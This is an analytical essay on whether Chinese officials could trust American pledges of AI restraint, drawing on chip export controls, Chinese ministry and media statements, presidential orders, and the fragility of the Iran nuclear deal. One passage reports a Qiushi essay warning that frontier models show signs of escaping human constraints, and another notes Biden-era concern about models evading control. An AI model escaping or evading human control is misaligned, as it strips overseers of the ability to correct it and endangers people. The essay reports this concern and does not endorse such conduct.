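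Chip sales and export controls are both poor measures of American restraint, because a government could sell chips to China while racing ahead in AI, or withhold them while slowing its own companies down. Restraint and chip policy are still hard to separate in Beijing, because an American slowdown combined with tight export controls could keep the United States ahead for longer.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, an American think tank, thinks Beijing is asking: if Washington wants China's help on frontier safety while restricting its computing power, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (Castillo and Chan, 2026, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development*).

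The Fudan researchers noticed a similar gap in the American offer of dialogue. Treasury Secretary Bessent had described a protocol to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", and said the two countries were talking because America was in the lead. The researchers point out that this framing shifts attention from military competition between the two states. It gives both governments a shared enemy without requiring either to limit itself.

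China's Ministry of Commerce repeatedly raised American pressure on Chinese companies in the second half of 2026. In Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), published in July, a spokesperson accused Washington of "AI hegemony". US officials had accused Chinese companies of stealing from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. The spokesperson replied that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

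American security agencies repeated the accusation in September. The ministry responded that Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony and computing power monopoly", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). In October the ministry objected to an order that federal civilian agencies stop using Chinese AI products, calling it an abuse of national security, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry also asked the United States to "make good use" of the new AI dialogue.

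By 17 November, Chinese officials were responding to a new US move that made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips in overseas data centres. Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026), a Russian state media report, says that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and that foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of economic coercion. Xi and Trump still met in Shenzhen two days later.

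In all four of its statements, the commerce ministry threatened to retaliate and asked to talk. This formula hardly changed as the American measures grew more severe, so the wording of any one statement tells us little about what the ministry thought of Washington that month. Together, the statements do show which American actions Beijing chose to answer. Beijing wanted fewer restrictions on Chinese companies, and it didn't ask Washington in any of the four statements to restrain American ones.

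### "Slow down" and "no moratorium"

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on leading AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the idea. This should have been promising to a Chinese official looking for American restraint, but Amodei also wanted stronger chip controls, warned that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger", and hoped such measures would widen America's lead over the next three to five years.

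Two days later a reporter asked the foreign ministry about both parts of the essay. English-language reports say Guo condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". In Xinhua's Chinese report, the phrase translated as "fear-mongering" is closer to "spreading all kinds of threat narratives". "Fear-mongering" can sound like a dismissal of warnings about AI itself, but "threat narratives" could just as well mean talk of a Chinese threat, which the reporter had mentioned. Guo did not say whether China thought a slowdown was a good idea or would join one.

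The commerce ministry's complaint about hegemony was a response to the American security agencies, made three days before Amodei published anything. Even so, it sometimes appears alongside Guo's answer, as in the report by Castillo and Chan.

A Global Times editorial, less careful than Guo, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI. The newspaper also interviewed experts for *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). Xiao thought Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who had once worked with Amodei, argued that AI companies gain from making their technology seem dangerous, because governments then treat them as strategic infrastructure and investors value them more highly.

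Two days later the paper extended the argument to the whole American debate. House Speaker Mike Johnson had rejected a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, and Bessent also stressed the need to stay ahead. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reports that several Chinese experts think both camps share the aim of containing China and preserving American hegemony. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, predicted that "no company will actually slow down" and said each wanted the others to slow down while it kept going.

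Amodei's text gives this interpretation some support. According to a Reuters account that the paper cites, he wanted democracies to slow down only as far as they could without losing their lead over China. As a theory of American policy, though, the interpretation treats both a call to slow down and a refusal to slow down as proof that Americans want to contain China, so neither can count as evidence for it. No American proposal could persuade someone who reasons this way unless it also dropped the controls on China.

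A third article, Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026), makes a stronger case by looking at what the companies did. It argues that a company that truly wanted a slowdown would act as it speaks. But Anthropic had agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years and about $1.25 billion a month with SpaceX, and Amodei's essay came out a day after news of Anthropic's plans to sell shares. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month.

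The paper applies the logic of costly signals fairly well here. The spending shows that the executives had given up little so far to back their statements. It doesn't prove they were insincere, because a company that sincerely wanted everyone to slow down together would have reason to keep buying computing power until the others agreed. Some of the article's best lines again come from Americans, including Sacks, who called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning an attempt by companies to shape rules in their own favour.

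*US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), in Global Times, quotes Xin Qiang, deputy director of Fudan's Center for American Studies, as saying that Americans feared China would catch up if they slowed down or tightened regulation. As a result, he said, safety and long-term risks were "in danger of being pushed aside". His concern assumes that the risks are real and that a less frightened United States might take them more seriously. It also suggests that American restraint depends partly on what Washington expects from Beijing, which would leave room for negotiation that Ma's view of safety as a pretext does not.

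### Calls for cooperation, and warnings about AI itself

The Party's main newspaper had taken a warmer tone in June, when both governments were preparing for talks. *World does not want 'AI Iron Curtain', China's Communist Party mouthpiece says* (Tian, 2026) describes a *People's Daily* commentary that called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation between the two countries. The commentary accepted that they would also compete, and warned against dividing AI into rival spheres of influence.

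The commentary still criticised chip controls, investment restrictions and limits on cloud computing, but it blamed them on "some people" in the United States with a zero-sum mentality. That wording left room to deal with Trump, who had just agreed to a dialogue. The Party's newspaper would have been very unlikely to publish the commentary if Xi had already decided that talks were pointless, though he may have wanted them for reasons other than AI safety, such as trade.

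Senior Chinese figures have also expressed their own concerns about AI. Castillo and Chan note that the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency, called in an article for faster work on a system to prevent and manage AI security risks. In November, the *Qiushi* essay *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* went further. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, the China specialist who had doubted that safety rules slow developers much, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

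The *Qiushi* essay is hard to reconcile with the views of the *Global Times* experts who treated American warnings as marketing. It deserves more weight than their comments because the Party uses *Qiushi* to explain its thinking to its own members, and because a warning that AI might escape control does not help Chinese companies sell models abroad.

This doesn't mean Beijing is ready to slow down. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who lectured China's Politburo on AI in 2018, said in December that development was paramount. An official could agree with both Gao and *Qiushi* and conclude that China must build advanced AI quickly while learning to control it, as many people in Washington have concluded about America.

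### What public statements can show

Chinese statements about the United States are also signals, meant for several audiences. Beijing wants Washington to lift its chip controls, so it has reason to describe them as proof of bad faith whatever it privately believes. It also wants developing countries to see China as the more generous partner. An English-language article in Global Times serves both purposes with little effort or risk, and a government that trusted American intentions might publish much the same thing.

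Statements that work against the speaker's interest are more informative. The Fudan researchers acknowledged that the US government was paying more attention to dangerous models, when they could have portrayed the country as wholly reckless. Xin took the American safety debate seriously rather than dismissing it. In September, welcoming a proposal that the strongest American companies slow down would also have suited Beijing. Guo did not welcome it, which suggests that officials either did not believe it or feared having to reciprocate.

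American and Chinese leaders may also have somewhat different technologies in mind when they discuss AI. Sheehan, one of a dozen specialists interviewed for Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), said that Americans judge every development by whether it brings artificial general intelligence (AGI) closer, meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. He said China's leaders have not adopted that view and see AI mainly as something to add to manufacturing, science and other industries. This would help explain why China's commerce ministry responds to so many American moves on AI, and why its statements read like trade complaints.

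Public impressions can be wrong, however. Some American experts long insisted that Chinese developers were not seriously trying to build AGI. Then a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026 showed that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, was devoted to it. If outsiders could misjudge a famous company's main goal, they should not be too confident that they know what Xi's advisers tell him in private about American presidents.

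Chinese companies are short of advanced chips, so passing up H200s would slow them down, at least for a while. According to the Fudan University researchers, Beijing was still prepared to be very cautious about buying them, because a later American decision could cut off the supply. Its willingness to accept that delay is better evidence that Chinese officials expect American policy to keep changing than what they say at a press conference.

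## What could a careful observer in Beijing infer?

Chinese officials can expect American AI policy to keep changing without knowing why, but what they should do next depends on the reason. If the policy changed in 2025 because Trump worries less about AI than Biden did, Beijing could wait for a president who worries more. Waiting would be pointless if both presidents wanted the same lead over China and disagreed only about how to keep it. Both may also have been mainly addressing Americans, in which case the order and the plan reveal little about how Washington would respond to a serious Chinese offer.

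### Three explanations of one record

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the 2023 order, its revocation and the AI Action Plan.

| Explanation | What the 2023 order should contain | What the revocation should look like | What the Action Plan should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents differ on restraint | Duties that help safety more than speed, and an opening to China | An end to those duties, with nothing similar in their place | No opening to China, and caution treated as a cost |
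| Every president wants the lead | Only duties that a racing government could also use | A change of tools that spares whatever works against China | The same goal in blunter words |
| Domestic politics drives AI policy | Something for each group of the president's supporters | A campaign promise kept, for reasons aimed at voters | Rewards for a new set of supporters, with China mentioned where it helps |

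The best evidence that presidents differ is Biden's commitment to promote safety principles with competitors, which has no equivalent in Trump's plan. Biden's first principle, as printed in the Federal Register, also called for ways to find and reduce the risks of AI systems "before they are put to use". Trump's conduct in 2026 fits this explanation less well, because within a year and a half he had created a voluntary review of new models. A president with no interest in restraint would be expected to leave Biden's reporting duty unreplaced.

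The main support for the view that every president wants the lead comes from Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. A year before the order, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) rejected the old policy of staying only "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors in key technologies and said America had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in some of them. His examples were advanced logic and memory chips, and a government could want the best chips without wanting to build the most dangerous model first. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes Axios reporters who heard from Biden's senior officials in January 2025 that every move was meant "to keep China from beating us to the AI punch". Biden's interest in models that evade human control is harder to explain this way.

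Domestic politics explains much of what surrounds the frontier-model provisions. Most of Biden's order dealt with matters such as workers' rights and discrimination. Trump's party promised to repeal it, saying it imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and Trump himself tied the promise to censorship. The race language also had domestic origins. Transformer recounts that the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Six months later the White House published *Winning the Race*, and one of the three officials who signed its introduction, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI. This shows that the slogan was already a way of lobbying Washington, though it doesn't prove that the advertisement inspired the plan.

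The weakness of the domestic explanation is that it is hard to refute, because almost anything a president does will please somebody at home. The three explanations can also all be true at once. A president might want the lead in AI, care somewhat about safety, and choose his words for voters.

All three explanations predict the revocation, so it does little to show which is right. A few days later, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, defended it by pointing to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released its R1 model on the day Trump revoked the order. Sacks said the release showed that Trump was right, because the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". Taken literally, his objection was only to one-sided restraint, which leaves room for mutual restraint. But he gave this reason after the event, and in 2026 he opposed even a voluntary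 review, so Beijing would be unwise to rely on it. An American reply to a concrete offer of mutual limits would show much more about which explanation is right, but Beijing has made no such offer in public.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an analyst in Beijing initially sees a 30 percent chance that Washington would hold back on some dangerous capability if China did. This number and the others in the example are invented to show how the reasoning works.

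The analyst first converts the probability that the claim is true into odds by dividing it by the probability that the claim is false. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence from a restrained government divided by the probability of seeing it from a racing one.

- Starting point: 0.30 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.43.
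- The 2023 order, with a ratio of 1.5: 0.43 × 1.5 ≈ 0.64, a probability of about 39 percent.
- The Action Plan, with a ratio of 0.5: 0.64 × 0.5 ≈ 0.32, or about 24 percent.
- The Action Plan, with a ratio of 0.9 because the language was mostly for voters: 0.64 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58, or about 37 percent.

Two analysts who agree on what both documents say could thus reach results 13 percentage points apart, more than the whole effect of Biden's order, if they disagree about the plan's intended audience. An analyst who can't decide between the two readings might settle on a ratio of 0.7, which gives 31 percent. The order and the plan would then almost cancel out.

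The ratio of 1.5 for the order is generous, because its reporting duties alone suggest a ratio only slightly above 1. A ratio of 1.1 would raise the starting estimate from 30 to 32 percent.

This calculation omits the revocation because it added little evidence once Trump had won the election. At a rally in Iowa in December 2023, weeks after Biden signed the order, Trump had promised to revoke it "on Day One". Nine days after the election, Lovelace (2024) reported that AI policy experts expected him to keep the promise. Even if Trump had been privately willing to limit dangerous models, he would probably have kept it, since he disliked other parts of the order and could write his own rules later.

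Suppose, using invented numbers, that a restrained president had a 95 percent chance of revoking the order and a racing one had a 98 percent chance. The ratio is 0.97, which lowers the analyst's estimate from 39 to 38 percent. If Trump had kept the order, the analyst would have learned much more. A restrained president had a 5 percent chance of keeping it and a racing one had a 2 percent chance, a ratio of 2.5, which would have raised the estimate to 62 percent.

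Multiplying ratios is also valid only if each piece of evidence adds something to the earlier ones. Anyone who had taken the rally promise seriously already expected most of what followed. An analyst who counted the rally, the party platform, the revocation, the order Trump signed three days later and the Action Plan as five separate pieces of evidence, each with a ratio of 0.5, would wrongly lower the estimate from 39 percent to 2 percent.

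Weak evidence can still strongly affect a debate. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai when the White House published its plan. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting there said the plan's opening line about "global dominance" made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A Chinese official who already wanted to race could quote that line to colleagues, whatever weight a careful analyst would give it.

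### Each president as a new case

The calculation so far uses Biden's order and Trump's plan as evidence about a single actor, Washington. But any willingness Biden had to hold back stopped shaping policy when he left office. If the analyst treats each president separately, the order is not evidence about Trump, and the estimate for him starts again at 30 percent. The Action Plan then lowers it to about 18 percent with a ratio of 0.5, or 28 percent with a ratio of 0.9. By the same reasoning, the analyst shouldn't count the plan against whoever takes office in January 2029.

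Some influences on US policy persist from one president to the next. Many civil servants stay, Congress changes more slowly than the White House, and China remains the main competitor. What Beijing learns about these influences under one president still applies under the next, though what it learns about a president's private preferences mostly doesn't.

What the analyst can carry forward is an estimate of how often policy turns. A simple way to make one from very few cases is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of reversals and two to the number of opportunities. Between 2023 and 2025 there was one change of party in the White House, and it brought one reversal:

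(1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 2) = 2/3

The analyst would therefore put the chance of another reversal at the next change of party at about 67 percent. One case is very little evidence, and a single handover without a reversal would lower the estimate to 50 percent. The estimate also depends on what counts as a reversal. Trump ended the reports from American developers, but both presidents wanted more data centres and closer monitoring of foreign cloud customers. An analyst who counted each policy separately would get a lower rate of reversal.

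Frequent reversals should also make Beijing less sure of American hostility. If US promises of caution tend not to last, the same is true of its vows of dominance. A Chinese government that committed itself to a ten-year race because of a 2025 plan would be relying too heavily on that plan.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2026

Export controls might seem better evidence than anything in the order or the plan, because they cost American companies sales. They have also lasted through both presidencies, though their direction has changed several times.

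Three weeks after Sullivan's speech, the Commerce Department imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips for China. In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) wrote that China was using such chips for military planning, weapons design and surveillance. The bureau would review most licence applications under a "presumption of denial". Americans also needed a licence to help make the most advanced chips in China, even if they couldn't tell what the chips were for. The controls came nearly two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and so before most public talk of an AI race.

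A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security closed gaps in the controls. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes a new limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power relative to its area, meant to stop manufacturers from designing around the older limit. The rules also extended licence requirements to the foreign subsidiaries of companies headquartered in China. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the rules kept a "clear focus on military applications". Biden signed his AI order 13 days later.

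Biden's administration issued another chip rule, the "AI Diffusion Rule", five days before he left office. It would have required licences worldwide for certain chips and imposed the first export controls on model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that it would have burdened American companies and treated dozens of countries as "second-tier". But on the same day, the bureau warned companies about the risks of using Huawei's AI chips and of letting Chinese developers train models on American ones.

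Trump's approach to direct sales was less steady. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration halted exports of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to meet US limits on exports to China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the more powerful H200 in return for a 25 percent fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a legal news site. The rule implementing this replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review.

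| Date | American decision | Chinese access to American chips | Effect on American AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls | Tighter | None |
| October 2023 | Gaps closed | Tighter | None |
| January 2025 | Diffusion rule | Tighter, with licences required worldwide | Licences to export some model weights |
| April 2025 | H20 sales halted | Tighter | None |
| May 2025 | Diffusion rule withdrawn | Looser worldwide, with new warnings about China | Licences for weights dropped |
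| July 2025 | H20 sales allowed | Looser | None |
| January 2026 | H200 sales considered case by case | Looser | First claim on supply |
| November 2026 | New limits on renting chips abroad | Tighter | None |

Each of these decisions under Biden made it harder for China to obtain American chips, but under Trump the policy changed direction twice in nineteen months.

The November rule also shows why it can be a mistake to treat even one administration as a single actor. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) notes that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, an unusual statement for a department to make about its own rule. A few days earlier, Bessent had complained that Commerce was slow to restrict Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation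 for possibly diverting Nvidia chips to China. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports Trump's suggestion that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster. The November rule might therefore reflect the Treasury's success in a dispute that week rather than Washington's settled view of China.

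### Buying time or building a lead?

For most of this period the United States tried to slow China's AI developers while placing few limits on its own. A Chinese observer would most naturally read this as the pursuit of a lead. But a cautious government might also build a lead first, so that it could slow down at home without falling behind.

The two kinds of government would behave differently later, when the cautious one had to give up some of its lead to slow development. Biden never did this. By the time he left office, his administration had restricted China's access to chips for more than two years and had not capped any American training runs. This is evidence against American restraint, though perhaps weak evidence, because no model in those years had shown dangers as plain as the ones that alarmed officials in 2026. Biden also lacked a statute that would have let him impose a cap.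 Trump had both a lead and a model that frightened his own officials, and he chose a voluntary review of up to 30 days.

Chip sales are harder to reconcile with Sullivan's "as large of a lead as possible", because a government that wanted the widest possible gap in computing power would have approved none. *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026) reports that by 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200s and comparable AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number the two manufacturers had requested.

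The approvals also weaken the explanation that officials had given for the controls. They included 75,000 chips for Alibaba and 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, and the Pentagon has identified both companies as having ties to the Chinese military. If military use had been the overriding concern, as Raimondo's statement suggested, it was odd to approve these companies. A reader in Beijing could conclude either that the military argument was always a pretext or that Trump's officials gave it less weight than Biden's had. The second explanation seems at least as likely.

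However, an approved sale doesn't always lead to a delivery. Reportedly, no H200s had reached China by the May summit, which *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes to Chinese restrictions on purchases. In July, Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026). Sales then picked up. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) puts licensed sales of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, at $2.4 billion for the third quarter. By November, however, the company had stopped shipping them to China.

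Selling chips to a rival is still different from slowing one's own AI development. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows sales that speed up Chinese developers, as long as those sales do not slow American developers. An exporter must certify that its sales to China will not delay any order from a customer in the United States or use factory capacity needed for American buyers. Its shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. The bureau wrote that it wanted to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not overtake those of the United States.

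Trump asked for a quarter of the revenue from the chips. A government interested in mutual restraint could instead have offered them in return for Chinese limits on dangerous models and accepted similar limits itself. The conditions cover supply, security, military use and remote access, but not how a Chinese buyer would test or limit the models it trained. The US trade representative said the two governments did not discuss chip controls at the May summit.

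The sales therefore do little to change the estimate of American restraint. They help more in choosing among the explanations, because they count against the idea that every president wants the same kind of lead. Trump's officials may have wanted a lead measured by how much of the world runs on American technology. Kessler's stated reason for selling the H200, in a January press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security, was that it would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". Domestic politics would explain the sales about as well, since they pleased Nvidia and brought money to the government.

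### The case for believing Biden

A Chinese analyst's best argument that the 2023 order was sincere would treat the order and the chip controls as two parts of one policy. The controls gave the United States time, and the order gave officials the information they needed to decide whether to use that time to slow down. The second round of chip rules and the order came less than two weeks apart, and the order's provisions on foreign cloud customers served both parts of the policy.

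The people involved make it more plausible that US officials sincerely feared what American companies might build while also wanting to keep China behind. Transformer, drawing on a report in *WIRED*, traces the key work on the controls to a small group that included Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford. After ChatGPT appeared, several senior officials became more worried about artificial general intelligence.

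Biden's officials also acted on the order's promise to engage competitors. Chris McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he recalls that American technical experts at the 2024 Geneva talks set out the risks they thought the two countries shared most, which suggests that the order's language about competitors was sincere. Later that year Biden and Xi agreed to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons under human control. Sullivan later described the approach on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution as to "compete like hell, but intensively manage that competition".

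The order also gave Trump something to attack within weeks, but Biden probably risked few votes by keeping it. Fortune (2024) observed during the campaign that AI had not become a top concern for voters.

This evidence makes the invented ratio of 1.5 more reasonable than the order's text alone does. It supports the claim that Biden's officials took the dangers seriously. It gives weaker support to the claim that they would have slowed American companies down, because some of their beliefs gave them reasons not to. According to Transformer, the idea that whoever reached artificial general intelligence first would gain lasting dominance became popular in Washington during the same years. Someone who believed that would have found it very hard to pause, however frightened they were.

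McGuire's proposal for the future has a similar difficulty. He estimates that China is about eight months behind in AI, and that much tighter export controls could widen the gap to 18 or 24 months. Beijing would then see talks as in its interest, he argues, even if they placed only modest limits on American capabilities. China would have "little leverage", but it would keep its side of an agreement for fear that superior American models would detect cheating. He does not explain why the United States would keep its side if it were that far ahead and China had little leverage.

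## Can an order that the next president may cancel carry a commitment?

Whatever held China to the agreement McGuire proposes, a president who wanted to leave it might need only a pen, if nothing more than an executive order stood behind the American side. The sceptical argument about such orders has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A commitment is worth something to a rival only if it outlasts the wish to break it.
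2. An executive order lasts only until a president signs another one.
3. The White House changes hands often, and the newcomers tend to have campaigned against their predecessors' policies.
4. A rival should therefore give little weight to restraint that rests on an executive order.

Biden's order fits this argument closely. Trump revoked it on his first day in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. But this is a single case, and all three of the argument's premises are weaker than they look.

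### How often presidents revoke orders

The second premise is legally correct. The political scientist Sharece Thrower points out in *Trump's executive orders can make change* that courts can end an order too. But in practice, presidents leave most inherited orders alone. In *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, Thrower (2017) studied the orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013, and found that how long an order lasts depends on its own features and on the later political climate.

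*Executive action that lasts*, an article in the *Journal of Public Policy*, extends her data to nearly 6,500 orders issued up to January 2021. Presidents never revoked 74 percent of the non-ceremonial orders. The average chance of revocation during the next presidential term was 11 percent, and it rose by about 4.5 percentage points, to just under one in six, if the next president came from the other party.

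These averages include many routine orders. In 1986 Ronald Reagan revoked more than 360 obsolete orders at once, nearly a quarter of the revocations in Thrower's original data. An order that a party has promised by name to repeal is much more likely to be revoked than an obscure one.

The averages may also be out of date. According to the manuscript *Between Two Fires*, George W. Bush revoked 25 Clinton orders in his first year, Obama revoked nine Bush orders in his first year, and Trump revoked 11 Obama orders after taking office in 2017. In January 2025 Trump revoked 78 orders and memoranda in one day. The 2025 figure is not strictly comparable because it includes memoranda, but the difference is large.

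Whether an order lasts depends partly on what it does. Some orders move, release or set aside government property or staff, which is hard to undo. Others set a rule that officials must keep enforcing. *Executive action that lasts* finds that presidents revoked 21 percent of the first kind and 30 percent of the second. One of its cases is Obama's 2015 order recalling military equipment, including tracked armoured vehicles, from local police. Trump revoked it in 2017, but this had no practical effect on the distribution of surplus weapons, partly because the Defense Department had already scrapped much of the returned equipment.

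Biden's reporting duty was the more fragile kind of order because it needed continuing enforcement. Most modern orders are of this kind. The share of orders that directly change what the government owns or whom it employs has fallen from more than half before the early 1950s to about a fifth since Reagan.

*Between Two Fires* adds that presidents are less likely to alter old orders when they face a hostile or united Congress, or when the public disapproves of them. Neither condition protected Executive Order 14110, because Republicans controlled both houses in January 2025 and few voters would have noticed whether a handful of AI companies filed reports with the Commerce Department.

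The third premise holds up better than the second. The presidency changed party in 11 of the 19 elections from 1952 to 2024, including each of the last three.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The standard example of an American commitment that ended with a change of president is the nuclear agreement that Iran reached with the United States and five other powers in July 2015. Iran accepted inspections and limits on enriching uranium in return for sanctions relief. The Obama administration treated the agreement as a political commitment and did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. The Congressional Research Service (2015) explains that such commitments leave existing legal powers and obligations unchanged, though they may carry considerable moral weight.

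In March 2015 Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republicans wrote an open letter to Iran's leaders, saying that the next president could end an agreement "with the stroke of a pen". Myrick (2026), in *Five Questions on Polarization and International Politics*, uses the letter to show how polarization can undermine an advantage that democracies normally have in negotiations. A president can usually extract concessions by pointing to a sceptical Congress that has to approve the result. But here many Republicans had more to gain from wrecking the talks than from improving the terms. Myrick recalls that many in the White House had at first expected moderate Republicans to support the deal.

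Trump left the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018, although international inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its limits. Wendy Sherman, who had led the American negotiators, feared that other countries would have "less reason to trust Washington on future deals". When Biden tried to revive the agreement in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would leave it again. Biden's officials replied that no president could give one.

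The case supports the sceptical argument, but it also shows that a commitment can be useful before it fails. Trump kept waiving the sanctions for more than fifteen months before he withdrew, and Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year afterwards. The agreement restrained Iran's nuclear programme for more than three years.

Iran's concessions were also harder to reverse than those of the United States. Iran shipped most of its enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, while the United States mainly stopped enforcing sanctions that it could reimpose at any time. A Chinese negotiator who had studied the deal would be reluctant to take permanent steps in exchange for temporary ones.

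It is harder to say whether a treaty would have saved the deal. Myrick attributes the deal's fragility to its lack of bipartisan support. A treaty would have needed Republican votes in the Senate, and Obama would almost certainly not have found enough, so the realistic alternative may have been no agreement. By the spring of 2026 the United States was at war with Iran. Myrick hesitates to connect the war directly with the withdrawal, but wonders whether a bipartisan agreement could have prevented the war.

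### Whose reputation suffers?

Other governments will trust every later American promise less if they blame the United States for the withdrawal from the Iran deal, rather than blaming Trump and giving the next president a fresh start.

*Leader Influence and Reputation Formation in World Politics* (Renshon, Dafoe and Huth, 2018) tested which of these is more likely, using two experiments on Americans recruited online. In the first, 1,804 people read about a territorial dispute between two unnamed countries. The researchers varied whether one country had stood firm or backed down in earlier disputes, whether the same leader had been in charge then, and whether that leader had "complete" or "very little" control over foreign policy.

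Participants who learned that country A had stood firm before put the chance that it would do so again at 80 percent, against 35 percent among those who learned that it had backed down. Most of this gap, about 35 points, remained when A had since changed leaders. Having the same leader added 16 points to the gap if the leader had little influence and 24 if the leader had a lot. A second experiment, set in a detailed crisis between the United States and Iran, also found a large effect of past behaviour, but having the same leader added only 5 and 11 points, respectively.

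Renshon and colleagues conclude that reputations attach to both countries and leaders, and more strongly to leaders with more power over the decision. A president has about as much personal control over an executive order as over any American policy, so by this logic a rival should credit or blame mainly the president who signed it. The next president would then escape some of the blame for Trump's withdrawal from the Iran deal, but would also get little credit for Biden's caution.

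However, the experiments measured reputations for standing firm in a crisis, not for keeping promises. A country can gain a reputation for changing its policy at every election even if every leader is reliable. That reputation would belong to the country, however much each decision depended on the leader who made it.

The political scientist Kenneth Schultz also raised this concern in a 2017 article on polarization. According to the Niskanen Center, one of the four problems he identified is that the United States finds it harder to make commitments to allies and adversaries because policy swings sharply when a new party takes office. Drawing on Schultz, a former diplomat writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2020 complained that "commitments expire at the end of each administration".

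The voting record in Congress looks less divided. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council examined 678 prominent foreign policy votes between 1991 and 2014. At least 90 percent of each party voted on opposite sides in only 4 percent of these votes, while 56 percent showed strong agreement. But the figures end before the Iran deal and exclude what presidents did without asking Congress.

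Myrick lists technological competitiveness among the subjects on which the two parties still largely agree. If so, American policies meant to keep the United States ahead are more likely to survive an election than those that might slow it down.

Voters do little to protect such a commitment. Before the 2024 election, Myrick asked 4,000 Americans to react to imaginary crises, telling half that Kamala Harris was president and half that Trump was. People tended to approve of a response from their own party's president and disapprove of the same response from the other party's. A president who broke a promise of restraint could therefore expect forgiveness from supporters, which makes a public pledge less binding.

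Evidence on how foreigners view these reversals is patchy. For *The reputational consequences of polarization for American foreign policy*, Myrick (2022) surveyed about 2,000 British adults in October 2018, five months after Trump left the Iran deal. Those who first read that Republicans and Democrats increasingly disagree on policy were about 7 percentage points more likely to doubt that the United States would be a reliable partner in future, but their confidence in its existing commitments did not change significantly. Reading that Americans increasingly dislike members of the other party had no significant effect on either measure, so respondents seem to have worried that policy might change.

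A change of president may not repair damage to American credibility. Webley-Brown and Sukin (2025) ran an experiment in several countries on the credibility of American nuclear commitments and found little evidence that foreigners judged that credibility by stereotypes about either party. Peace Research Center Prague's summary of the study, *New cross-national survey data*, reports that polarization among the public lowered trust in the United States whichever party was in power.

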